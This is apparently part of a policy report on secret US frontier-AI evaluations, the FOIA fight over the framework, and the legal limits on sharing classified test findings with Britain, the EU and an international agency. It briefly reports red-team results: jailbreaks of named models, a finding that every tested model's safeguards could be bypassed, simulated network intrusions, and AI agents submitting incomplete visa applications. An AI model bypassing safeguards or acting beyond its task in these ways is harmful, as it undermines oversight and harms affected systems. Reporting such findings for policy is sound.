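White House staff presented the framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia on 4 August. Several people briefed on the meetings told Axios that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and "national security risks", but does not clearly define either phrase. The order had tied the label to cyber capability alone. If the leak is accurate, an outsider who learned that a model was covered could not be sure whether it had scored highly on the benchmark or had worried officials for some other reason.

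The framework covers only closed-source models, which developers keep on their own servers, so it leaves out open models that anyone can download. Nolan observes that these include the models that worry Washington most, those from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The NSA can still run the secret benchmark on them, but under the leaked definition they would not be covered frontier models whatever they scored. So an agency could not use the American label to compare American and Chinese models.

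During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and "employees" would have limited access. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff, which would be a serious restriction for a company that relies on its newest model daily. Officials also asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing at that stage gives better evidence about what the public will get, but leaves the developer less time to fix what the testers find.

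It is still unclear whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, published by Axios, reports that the European Union declined to comment and the British government did not reply. Partner status could matter more to an international agency than any summary of the NSA's results, because a trusted partner receives the model itself and could run its own tests on it. But the order calls for choosing partners to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. A power company fits that purpose far better than an agency that might use its access to accuse the United States of breaking an agreement.

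### The halt to CAISI's reports

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who told CAISI in June to pause its public reports while they carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times also ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied to preserve the centre's powers. The announcement of CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI had disappeared in May because White House officials told the centre to remove it while they completed the order, according to the same report. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied that many agencies were carrying out the president's AI plans and working closely together.

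The halt had one clear exception. On 23 July the centre and Britain's AISI jointly released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a report published by NIST on a model from Moonshot AI. It compared Kimi K3 with other models on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a given software vulnerability into a complete working attack, and included a margin of error for each result. Nothing similar seems to have followed. Officials had finished the framework by August, so the reason they gave for the halt should no longer have applied, but in November Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) still described the centre as having stopped publishing research.

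Some results still reach the public through the centre's partners. Scale AI tested about 30 frontier models on the 600 questions of DualChem, the chemistry benchmark it developed with the centre. The company told FedScoop that models typically got about half of the dual-use questions right and that the best got about 67%. Scale keeps the questions private, so outsiders can't check those scores.

The choice of a Chinese model as the exception may have been deliberate. In the national security memorandum of 5 June, the White House told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise analysing foreign AI technology that threatens the United States. It told the Secretary of State to plan how to share the findings with allies, again "as appropriate". The public text contains no matching instruction about American models. If officials keep to this approach, an international agency could expect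 the United States to share evidence about Chinese models but very little about its own. Chinese officials could reasonably call that evidence selective even if every figure in it were correct.

The memorandum ordered standard testing methods by 3 October, and White House officials were to review them "prior to publication, where appropriate". If published, the methods would reveal no results, but an agency could still use them to judge how hard American testers look for dangerous abilities.

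### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, and sued four federal bodies on 1 September. As it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), it wanted to know what the framework contains, which companies take part and what legal authority the government relies on. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or the threshold. It asked the court for a quick order because developers release new models every few weeks, and the government might use the framework to decide on several releases during a year of litigation.

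In mid-September the government released 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. Protect Democracy gave a copy to the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus, who learned little from it except that the director of the White House science office and the country's chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions (Marcus (2026), *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides then agreed on a narrower request, but the administration declined to hand over the main documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

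The refusal came in a letter of 30 October from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) gives the details from the accompanying index. Officials had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. One of the records was the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. They relied on three exemptions in the Act:

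- Exemption 1, which protects properly classified information;
- Exemption 3, which protects information that another statute keeps secret;
- Exemption 5, which protects privileged material such as internal deliberations and legal advice.

Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with the official's statement in August that the framework was unclassified. The official may have been mistaken, or somebody may have classified part of the document since. The text may also refer to the threshold or to some other secret detail of the benchmark.

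Exemption 5 looks open to challenge too. The Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975) that agencies cannot use it to hide the final policies they apply. Officials had also already explained this framework to companies outside the government. Officials could reply that a voluntary framework binds nobody, so it is not the kind of policy the court meant.

The Act also requires officials to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the secret parts. They decided that no part of the 60 pages qualified. This is a bad sign for an agency that hopes for sanitized findings, since producing them requires the same kind of separation. But a document released under the Act is available to everyone, including foreign spies, whereas an agency could promise to keep it confidential. The White House did brief the companies whose cooperation it needed, so an agency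 with something to offer in return, such as test results from other countries, might learn more than a member of the public could.

### Who checks the NSA

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. In the Federation's October paper, Mingyan Liu argues that nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to catch the Director's mistakes. Suppose he designates one model in September and declines to designate another in November. The second model may be weaker, or he may have raised the threshold, and an outsider could not tell which. The NSA also has an interest in these decisions. It breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so a model that alarms its defenders may be valuable to its hackers. There is no public evidence that this has affected a decision.

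Putting one office in charge has advantages. The NSA probably knows more about advanced cyberattacks than any other American body, and each extra reviewer adds delay and some risk of a leak. Hickok accepts that a secret benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Many safety regulators also write and apply their own rules. She replies that drug and car safety regulators publish their criteria and keep records that courts or independent experts can eventually review, whereas the order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives the government's auditors no role. I think this is the better form of the objection, because combining the powers would matter much less if other people could inspect how the Director used them.

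Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from its federally funded research and development centres. These are non-profits that work mainly for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They already have secure buildings and suitable technical staff, and they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, which would settle whether a foreign government could apply.

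The assessors might well catch a faulty test or an inconsistent decision, but they would do less to convince other countries. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already pays for much of their work, so they would be independent of the AI companies but not of the government. Hickok doubts that many foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use, and a second opinion from a Pentagon contractor would probably not change their minds. The assessors would be more persuasive if they published an unclassified account of how they had checked the benchmark, even if it left out the questions.

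The administration does not seem to have answered the proposal. Some members of Congress want a bigger change. Representative Lori Trahan is co-sponsoring the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led framework.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump has since moved further in the other direction. On 4 October he set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy and recommend how to oversee the technology, and chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes Clayton as now also leading broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is also on the Force. The Justice Department has formed its own task force to be its main point of contact with Clayton's, according to the National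 Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

The Force takes its name from "Super Intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI, so anyone looking for American rules on AI testing now has to search for both terms. It has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to report to the president, and no recommendations have appeared so far. Trump said that it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies (Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026)). He did not list foreign governments or international bodies.

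In an interview on 17 October, which MeriTalk (2026) reported, Clayton said that a central priority was how companies report incidents and how industry and government respond to them. The Force is considering making such reports mandatory. His examples included 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's AI agents had submitted through the State Department's website during testing.

Incident reports could be more useful to an international agency than the benchmark. They describe what a model did to a real system, and the system's owner, who may well be abroad, often has records that an outsider can compare with the developer's account. But the reports come after the harm, whereas the benchmark is meant to find a dangerous ability before release. Clayton's office could also classify the reports. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told AP that the appointments of Clayton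 and Michael show that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy.

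## The laws that govern passing secret findings abroad

An official needs legal authority to send a secret evaluation result to another country, and the kind of authority depends on what the result contains. In the United States, an act of Congress controls information about nuclear weapons, while a presidential order controls most other secrets. A president can quickly change the order or make an exception to it, but can't do either with the act. Agreements between governments then restrict what the recipient may do with the result, usually through originator control, which bars recipients from passing on secret information without the consent of the body that produced it.

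### Nuclear weapons information

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data to include all data on the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons. The government has long argued that this covers ideas that private citizens work out on their own, although no court has settled the point. If the government is right, an AI company's transcript can contain Restricted Data before any official has seen it. Anyone who shares such data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can face life imprisonment.

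Section 141 (*Policy of Commission* in the U.S. Code) forbids exchanges of Restricted Data with other nations except as section 144 allows. The ban is to last until an international arrangement provides "effective and enforceable international safeguards" against destructive uses of atomic energy. Section 144 allows such exchanges in four ways.

| Route | Who may receive the data | What the data may be for |
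|---|---|---|
| 144(a) | Another nation | Civilian reactors, nuclear materials, health and safety, but never weapon design |
| 144(b) | Another nation, or a regional defence organisation to which the United States belongs | Defence plans, training, judging what enemies could do with atomic weapons, compatible delivery systems |
| 144(c) | Another nation, which must have made "substantial progress" on atomic weapons to receive weapons data | Improving that nation's weapons, or work on military reactors |
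| 144(d) | Another nation | Controlling weapons and their materials, verifying a treaty, common standards for classification |

A global AI agency fits none of these descriptions. Only 144(b) mentions an organisation, which must be a regional defence body. That route is narrow even for a military alliance. Under the atomic information agreement of NATO (1965), NATO may pass American atomic information to its member states when a NATO mission requires it, but only to the people concerned with that mission.

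Section 144(d), which Congress added in 1994, looks more promising because it covers treaty verification, but the recipient must still be a nation. Under it, the United States could give Restricted Data to another government to help it verify an AI treaty, but not to the staff of the agency in charge of verification. Section 124, titled *International atomic pool* in the U.S. Code, lets the president cooperate with a group of nations, but only on non-military uses and only with the civilian data that 144(a) allows.

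Even an eligible nation has to sign an agreement for cooperation first. Section 123, printed with the U.S. Code's *Effect of international arrangements*, sets out the procedure for agreements on weapons data:

1. The recipient guarantees that it will not transfer Restricted Data to unauthorised people, or beyond its own jurisdiction, without American consent.
2. The Secretary of Energy or the Secretary of Defense submits the agreement to the president, who must determine in writing that it promotes the common defence and security without unreasonable risk.
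3. The agreement goes to Congress for 60 days of continuous session, a count that leaves out longer recesses. The foreign affairs and armed services committees of both houses receive it, and Congress can block it by enacting a joint resolution.

Under the section, the president can exempt some civilian agreements, but not agreements on weapons data, from requirements such as the guarantee.

Section 121 offers a way around all of this. Under it, any part of the Act has no force while it conflicts with an international arrangement made since August 1954, which the Act defines as a treaty or an agreement that Congress has approved. The founders of an agency could therefore write access to Restricted Data into its treaty or agreement. Two-thirds of the Senate would have to consent to a treaty, or both houses of Congress would have to approve an agreement, and it is hard to imagine either happening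 for a body whose staff came from many countries.

The Energy Department can also take information out of the Restricted Data category. Section 142 allows it to declassify data that it can publish without undue risk. The same section allows the department and the Director of National Intelligence to jointly remove the Restricted Data label from information about other countries' atomic programmes and protect it as an ordinary defence secret. An assessment of what a foreign weapons programme could do with an AI model might qualify.

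### The nuclear agreement with Britain

Britain receives American weapons information under the Mutual Defence Agreement, which the two countries signed on 3 July 1958 and have amended several times. The latest amendment removed the agreement's expiry date. President Biden submitted it to Congress on 29 July 2024, and it entered into force 108 days later, on 14 November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AUKUS Nuclear Cooperation*. A new agreement with a less familiar partner would probably take longer, and an AI developer may release several models in that time.

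The agreement permits exchanges only for listed purposes. One is to evaluate what potential enemies could do with atomic weapons. Another is to improve the recipient's own weapons, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-156* describes how the 2024 amendment clarified the types of information covered. Warning the public about a commercial AI model is not on the list. Under Article V of the 2014 version, the UK and US governments' *Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense Purposes* (2014), the recipient may use the information only to prepare and carry out defence plans, which include judging enemies' capabilities. Other uses are allowed only if the agreement specifically authorises them or the two governments agree on a civil use.

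Article VII explicitly covers passing information to international organisations. British officials may give one American nuclear secrets in only two cases. Either the United States authorises the transfer and confirms that its own laws would allow it to send the information there directly, or it has told Britain that it has already given the organisation that information. The original text, in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Co-operation on the uses of atomic energy for mutual defense purposes* (1959), required only American authorisation in the first case. Under the later wording, Britain cannot pass on information that the Atomic Energy Act bars the United States from sending directly, even if American officials approve.

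### Other classified information

Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) governs most American secrets outside the nuclear category. Officials may classify information under it only if the government owns or controls the information, produced it, or had it produced. They must also be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do, and the information must concern a listed subject, such as intelligence methods, weapons of mass destruction or the vulnerabilities of systems. A company that tests its own model for its own purposes does not create classified information of this kind just because the result is alarming. But a company working for the government that produces something that may need classifying must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which then has 30 days to decide.

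The order also forbids officials to classify information to hide a breach of the law, spare anyone embarrassment or restrain competition. A foreign government might suspect all three motives when Washington withholds the results of a test of an American product. But only people who already have authorised access to the information can use the order's procedure for challenging its classification, so an agency that had received nothing could not use it.

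For a long time, an American agency could not pass on another agency's secrets without that agency's permission. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Sharing other-agency classified information* explains that the order relaxed this "third-agency rule". An agency may now send another agency's information to a foreign government if a statute, a directive or the president allows it, or if the originating agency agrees. The order treats an international organisation of governments as a foreign government for this purpose. The originating agency can restore its veto by marking the document to require prior approval, as the eCFR's *Foreign disclosure of classified information* confirms. Officials therefore have clear authority to share a secret finding with an international agency, but nobody can require them to do so.

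Two sets of rules guide the decision, depending on the information:

- **Military information.** The National Disclosure Policy covers classified military information for foreign governments and international organisations. Officials must find that disclosure fits American foreign policy and military security, that the recipient will protect the information as well as the United States does, and that the benefit to the United States is at least equal to the value of the information. They should release no more than the purpose requires. An interagency committee led by the Defense Department can grant exceptions, as can the Secretary of Defense or his deputy.
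- **Intelligence.** The Director of National Intelligence sets the policy for disclosing intelligence abroad. Agencies such as the NSA apply it to what they produce, and may add restrictions to protect their sources.

The equal-benefit requirement could be a problem for an international agency with nothing to offer in exchange, because a warning would mostly benefit other countries.

An emergency rule also lets the head of an agency disclose classified information to people who would not normally qualify, when this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. Staff must keep the disclosure to a minimum and report it promptly to the originator, and the information remains classified. If a model were about to help criminals shut down hospitals, an official could use this rule to tell an international agency which systems to protect, but a general concern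 about what the model might do next year would not be enough.

Only senior officials acting through the proper channels can use these exceptions. A tester who warned a foreign government on her own initiative could lose her clearance and job. Federal law also makes it a crime for government employees to knowingly give classified information to a foreign government's representative without authorisation.

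### Intelligence for the United Nations

In 1995 sensitive American documents turned up unsecured in United Nations offices in Somalia. The following year Congress passed a restriction on giving intelligence to the UN, now section 3047 of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title. The UN, any affiliated organisation, and their officials and employees may not receive "United States intelligence information" unless the president certifies to the foreign affairs and intelligence committees of Congress that procedures are in place to protect the sources and methods behind it. The Director of National Intelligence must have set up these procedures and worked with the UN to see that it follows them.

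The president can waive this requirement by certifying in writing that the transfer serves American national security. The section forbids him to delegate this duty. Congress allowed the transfers but, until 2010, required the president to report each year on the types and volume of intelligence the UN received.

The section does not define "intelligence information", so it is less clear whether an AI evaluation counts. An NSA assessment that draws on intercepted messages almost certainly does, while a CAISI test that uses textbook questions probably does not, even if officials later classify the score. The results of the NSA's cyber benchmark fall between these cases, and government lawyers would have to decide whether they count.

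The founders of an international agency could avoid section 3047 by keeping the agency outside the UN system, an option that Guterres's proposal for a multilateral framework leaves open. Sharing a result would then require one fewer presidential signature, but it would still require the consent of the American body that produced the result. The agency might also lack the legitimacy that comes from the UN's almost universal membership.

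### What a security agreement requires

Governments that often exchange secrets usually sign a general security agreement, which sets out how each will protect the other's information but gives neither a right to receive any. The Netherlands and the United States signed theirs in 1960, and the *Security Implementing Arrangement for Operations* (1990), between the U.S. Department of Defense and the Dutch Ministry of Defence, contains the detailed procedures. Britain and the United States signed one in April 1961.

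Such agreements normally require four things of a recipient:

- **Vetting.** Everyone who sees the information needs a clearance and a need to know. Each government generally relies on the other's background checks. A note from the U.S. government accepts that employees with British clearances may see classified American defence equipment and data, for example.
- **Storage.** The recipient uses approved buildings, safes and computer networks, and lets the other side's security experts visit.
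- **Marking.** Every document shows who produced it and how secret it is, and the agreement sets out which levels correspond. This takes some care, since the United States has a Confidential level and Britain abolished its own in 2014.
- **No onward transfer.** The recipient uses the information only for the agreed purpose and gives it to nobody else without consent.

*Open Sesame*, in Outlook India, describes one such agreement, which also includes a duty to report any leak or possible leak. The ban on onward transfer is older than most of these agreements. Papers published by the U.S. State Department describe an early post-war policy under which Britain would ask for American consent before releasing American or joint information to third nations.

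Vetting would be the hardest requirement for an international agency to meet. The agency would have no police records or security service of its own, so it would have to rely on its inspectors' home governments to check them. The United States trusts British clearances because it has worked with British security officials for decades. It would be very unlikely to accept a Chinese inspector's clearance from the Chinese government, and China would be just as unlikely to accept an American inspector's clearance from the US government. The agency could restrict a file to inspectors of certain nationalities, but the excluded member countries would then have less reason to accept its conclusions.

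### British law

AISI's staff can mark a document "Sensitive" if it is at Official, the lowest British level, but needs tighter control. Britain's classification levels are government policy, and a marking does not by itself make disclosure a crime. Criminal liability comes from laws, mainly the Official Secrets Act 1989.

Section 3 of that Act covers confidential information that the government has obtained from another state or an international organisation. A civil servant or government contractor who makes a damaging disclosure of it without lawful authority commits an offence. Information counts as confidential if it was provided on terms that require confidence, or in circumstances that make it reasonable for the provider to expect confidence, even if it isn't classified. The fact that it is confidential may be enough to show that disclosure was likely to cause damage, without proof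 of any separate harm. The maximum sentence is two years. An AISI researcher who sent an unclassified American file to an international agency without permission could face prosecution if the Americans had provided it in confidence.

However, a civil servant has lawful authority to disclose information when doing so accords with her official duty. If British ministers properly instructed her to send the file, the Act would not stop her, even if the United States objected. In practice, the barrier would be Britain's promise to the United States, which would probably be reluctant to share the next result if Britain broke it. British governments depend heavily on American intelligence and nuclear cooperation and would be very unlikely to take that risk for an AI finding.

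Section 6 protects information that Britain shares abroad. If Britain gives an international agency defence or intelligence information in confidence and somebody leaks it without the agency's authority, a person in Britain who knowingly makes a further damaging disclosure can commit an offence. This would discourage republication in Britain, but it would do little about a leak in a country with no similar law.

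### European Union law

The EU has four levels of classification, from EU Restricted to EU Top Secret, and readers need a security clearance for all but the lowest. Council Decision 2013/488/EU lets the Council, which represents the member states, release its classified information to an international organisation. The Council decides case by case, weighing the content, the recipient's need to know and the advantage to the Union. If another body produced the information, the Council's staff must first get that body's written consent, so they would need American approval to pass on an American evaluation result.

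Much of what the EU learns about frontier models should be easier to share because it isn't classified. The AI Act allows the European Commission to request documents from developers and to evaluate general-purpose models itself. Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to protect what they obtain, including trade secrets and information whose release would harm national security. They may exchange confidential information with regulators in countries outside the EU that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. Lawyers could dispute whether an international AI agency qualifies, because the article refers to "regulatory authorities of third countries" and not to international organisations. The EU could settle this by amending the Act or through an express provision in the agency's founding treaty.

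EU member states keep control of their own secret tests. Article 2 of the AI Act leaves their powers over national security untouched and excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act still covers a chatbot on public sale that a defence ministry also uses. But if French officials ran a secret test of that chatbot, the Act would not oblige them to hand over the results. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets any member state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests.

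### Which restrictions officials can lift

Diplomats often say they "cannot" share a document when they mean nobody senior has agreed to it. An agency would need to know whether a statute forbids sharing or an official has simply not approved it, because it can lobby a minister for an exception but would have to persuade a legislature to change a statute.

| Restriction | Who can lift it |
|---|---|
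| Ban on giving Restricted Data to a global agency | Congress, or the makers of a treaty that the Senate accepts. The Energy Department can declassify particular facts |
| Executive Order 13526 | The originating agency or the president |
| National Disclosure Policy | The interagency committee, the Secretary of Defense or his deputy |
| Section 3047, for intelligence to UN bodies | The president personally, by written certification |
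| Britain's promise not to pass on American secrets | The American government, and for nuclear secrets only if American law would allow a direct transfer |
| EU rules on classified information | The originator, then the Council |
| Trade secrets that US officials hold | The company that owns them, unless another law authorises disclosure |

Trade secrets belong on the list because the US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority. An official at CAISI can't waive this protection just because she thinks the public interest requires disclosure. The table also shows that strict prohibitions cover a fairly small part of the subject, so most of the refusals an international agency received would be discretionary.

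### A nuclear finding

Physicists at Los Alamos, one of the Energy Department's weapons laboratories, ask a model to solve a weapon-design problem and find that its answer would work. Their report explains why the answer would work, so it contains Restricted Data.

The finding cannot go directly to AISI. Officials at the Energy and Defense departments, to whom the president has delegated his powers under 144(b) and 144(c), would have to approve the transfer, and it would have to serve one of the purposes in the Mutual Defence Agreement. The most suitable purpose is evaluating potential enemies' capabilities, because the finding bears on what a hostile state could do with the model. The two governments must jointly determine that the exchange is necessary for that purpose. The natural recipient is Britain's Ministry of Defence or its Atomic Weapons Establishment, where staff already handle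 such material. AISI belongs to the science department and advises on civilian technology, so it would need American agreement both to see the report and to use it for that work.

The report could go no further than Britain. The United States could not lawfully send the Restricted Data directly to an international agency, because such an agency is neither a nation nor a regional defence organisation, and Article VII prevents Britain from passing it on. Neither the president, the Secretary of Energy nor the British prime minister could waive this.

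Officials might still be able to send the agency a conclusion without the physics behind it. If the Energy Department decided that the sentence "this model gives serious help with weapon design" revealed no Restricted Data, the statutory ban would not apply to it. Officials could then classify the sentence under the executive order or publish it.

### A cyber finding

Testers working for the NSA run the secret cyber benchmark on an American model. The model breaks into a copy of a power company's network through a previously unknown software flaw. The NSA classifies the transcript and the score.

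The NSA can share both with Britain if it applies the disclosure rules and decides that the benefit outweighs the risk. Its usual partner is GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, which includes the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI would come after GCHQ, and the NSA could mark the file so that GCHQ needed the NSA's permission to show it to anyone at AISI. The developer may also have a say, because the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) makes the government's early access to models subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. A transfer abroad might therefore breach the terms on which the company submitted its model.

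The NSA would have to consent again before the file could go to an international agency, because its consent to a British reader does not extend to anyone else. It would probably require a security agreement first, and none exists because the agency has not been founded. If the agency belonged to the UN system and the file counted as intelligence, the president would also have to provide a certification or a waiver. American law does not bind AISI's staff in London, but an American official who authorised the British to deliver the file would have to comply with section 3047 just as if he had sent it himself.

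No statute permanently bars sharing this finding abroad. With the right signatures it could reach the international agency in a day, or possibly sooner under the emergency rule if an attack were imminent. Ordinarily it would most likely go no further than GCHQ, or AISI in a shortened form, because the NSA would gain little by sending it further. That could change once the software's maker had repaired the flaw.

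### An unclassified biological finding

University scientists under contract with CAISI find that a model can help beginners through a difficult laboratory procedure. They used published research and questions they wrote themselves, and no official has classified the results. Their report is hazardous and includes some of the developer's trade secrets.

CAISI and the developer can agree to send the report to AISI. A confidentiality agreement would normally cover the transfer, and AISI may already have one with the same company. The Commerce Department might have to license the export of certain technical details, depending on the organism and the recipient. American officials could also classify the report before it left, because the scientists produced it for the government and it concerns a possible weapon. The executive order protects basic research from classification only if it is "not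 clearly related to the national security", and it would be hard to show that this report meets that test.

If the finding stayed unclassified, AISI could forward it to an international agency with the consent of CAISI and the developer. The agency's staff would need a secure place to read it but no national clearances. An export licence might again be necessary, especially if some staff came from countries to which the United States restricts such exports. None of this requires action by the president, a treaty or an act of Congress. The agency could receive the complete finding. If it didn't, the reason would probably be that the company was protecting its product or that the two institutes had never agreed on how to handle dangerous files.

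AISI would have more freedom if it had run the test itself, with its own questions and its own access to the model. The result would be British information from the start, and AISI would need consent from the developer and the British government, but not from CAISI.

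## What national institutes now share with allies and publish

In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test advanced models together, share access to them, and exchange staff and research, according to AISI's list of its posts. That year they tested two models before release, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published reports on both by Christmas. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* summarises the results. The Claude model far outperformed others in biological research, and AISI found several ways to jailbreak it. OpenAI's o1 was about as good at biology as GPT-4o, the OpenAI model used for comparison, and carried similar cyber risks.

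An international agency could have used these reports because they named the models and covered biology as well as hacking. When Raconteur wrote in early 2026, AISI had published no other detailed performance report on a particular model. It had also released figures from tests of 22 unnamed models. Testers had made 1.8 million attempts to get past the safeguards and carry out forbidden tasks, and every model proved vulnerable. A government can learn from these figures that safeguards are generally weak, but not which product to worry about.

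The two institutes still work together, as their joint report of July 2026 on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shows. They gave the Chinese model ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the attack once. They also ran ExploitBench, whose 41 tasks use recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading American models did so in 20 tasks on average. NIST says the testers had disabled safeguards on the American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

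So the institutes can design tests together, compare versions of American models that the public cannot use, and agree on what to publish, even after the halt to CAISI's own reports. But Kimi K3 was an easy choice because Moonshot AI planned to let anyone download it within days, so the institutes had no privileged access to protect. AISI's list of posts shows no joint test of an unreleased American model since o1.

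### Canada and other partners

Britain and Canada have said more about how they will share sensitive findings. They renewed their 2024 partnership on 13 October 2026. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they promise to share more information, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". Five Eyes is the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its members already have secure networks, cleared staff and rules for handling one another's secrets, so Britain and Canada do not need a separate system for AI.

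The two governments do not explain what counts as sensitive reporting. It could mean a warning about a particular model, intelligence on how criminals use AI, or both. The governments will set up regular exchanges on capabilities, risks and evaluation methods, but they are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

Sending a finding through Five Eyes could make it harder for an international agency to get. Once officials turn an unclassified test result into an intelligence report, originator control and the countries' security agreements will usually apply. A Canadian official who wanted to warn the agency about a British finding would then need Britain's consent. Only four of the International Network's ten members belong to Five Eyes, so France or Japan might not know the report existed.

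The five countries' cyber agencies sometimes speak publicly about AI. In the *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement on the AI shift*, which the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published in June 2026, they urged business leaders to prepare for AI-driven attacks. A warning this general gives an international agency little help in judging a particular model.

AISI's other agreements are mostly about knowledge and methods. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety* (2026) describes an agreement with Britain to share information on emerging capabilities, risks and good testing practice. Australia was still setting up its own institute when it signed in May. Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on 30 June. Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said in April that many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work, as ARY News'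 *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported. One possible reason, according to CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards*, is that governments do not want to depend on developers' own claims or on classified American assessments.

### What the International Network exchanges

The International Network includes more countries than Five Eyes, but its members have mainly exchanged methods. In their first joint exercise, in November 2024, they tested Meta's freely downloadable Llama 3.1 model on general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. A July 2025 exercise on AI agents covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. AISI said the exercise was meant to improve methods for testing agents. Neither exercise seems to have involved nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or any secret results.

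In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first guide for independent testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Every page is marked "Official", the lowest British classification. The guide covers tests that a computer can grade, and much of its advice would help an agency decide what to ask for. It advises testers to score every model by the same criteria, though they may need different prompts to get the best performance from each. They should also record the model version, its settings and whether safeguards were on, describe any jailbreaks they tried, and keep full logs.

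The guide also recommends splitting the questions into separate sets. Testers use a few to explore, 70–80% to improve their prompts, and keep the remaining 20–30% unseen until the final run. Otherwise they may fit their prompts to particular questions and overestimate the model. With a small secret test, this leaves few questions for the final score. A laboratory with only 40 questions would have 8 to 12 left, and with ten, each extra correct answer would raise the score by ten percentage points. The guide calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the sets usually matters more. An agency that received only a percentage from a secret test should ask how many questions it was based on.

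The guide leaves out much of the evidence that would matter most in a dispute over weapons. It excludes red-teaming, tests of agents, expert assessments and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with a model than without it. It also leaves out how to interpret results. A claim that a model seriously helps with a biological weapon would probably rest on expert assessment or an uplift study, so two Network members could follow the guide and still have no agreed way to settle it.

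Canada's AI Safety Institute comes closer to the problem in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a companion post on the website of the Canadian industry department. It advises testers to withhold sets of questions and answers about weapons or cyberattacks, and to publish an account of how they built and checked each set, with invented examples if possible. It distinguishes three audiences:

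- the public, who should get enough to understand the result but nothing that would help an attacker;
- trusted bodies, which could receive more under suitable controls;
- developers, who may need every detail of a weakness in order to repair it.

The post lists governments, evaluation networks and "independent oversight bodies" as potential trusted bodies, and suggests that testers could securely send jailbreak methods to Network members. An international agency could reasonably ask for the same treatment. But no government has to follow this advice, and it does not address classified information.

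The US export controls of June 2026 showed that Network members can't count on hearing much from Washington. The controls, which covered Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026) reported that when the institutes met in Seoul the next month, delegates asked for earlier access to relevant US government information before Washington took similar steps. Their request suggests that the Network had not already given them the evidence behind the controls.

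### What AISI has published about cyberattacks

AISI has shown that a government can publish quite detailed results about a dangerous ability. Its best-known cyber test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The model starts without passwords and has to find weaknesses, steal login details, move between parts of the network and reach a protected database (The Decoder, *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*). AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

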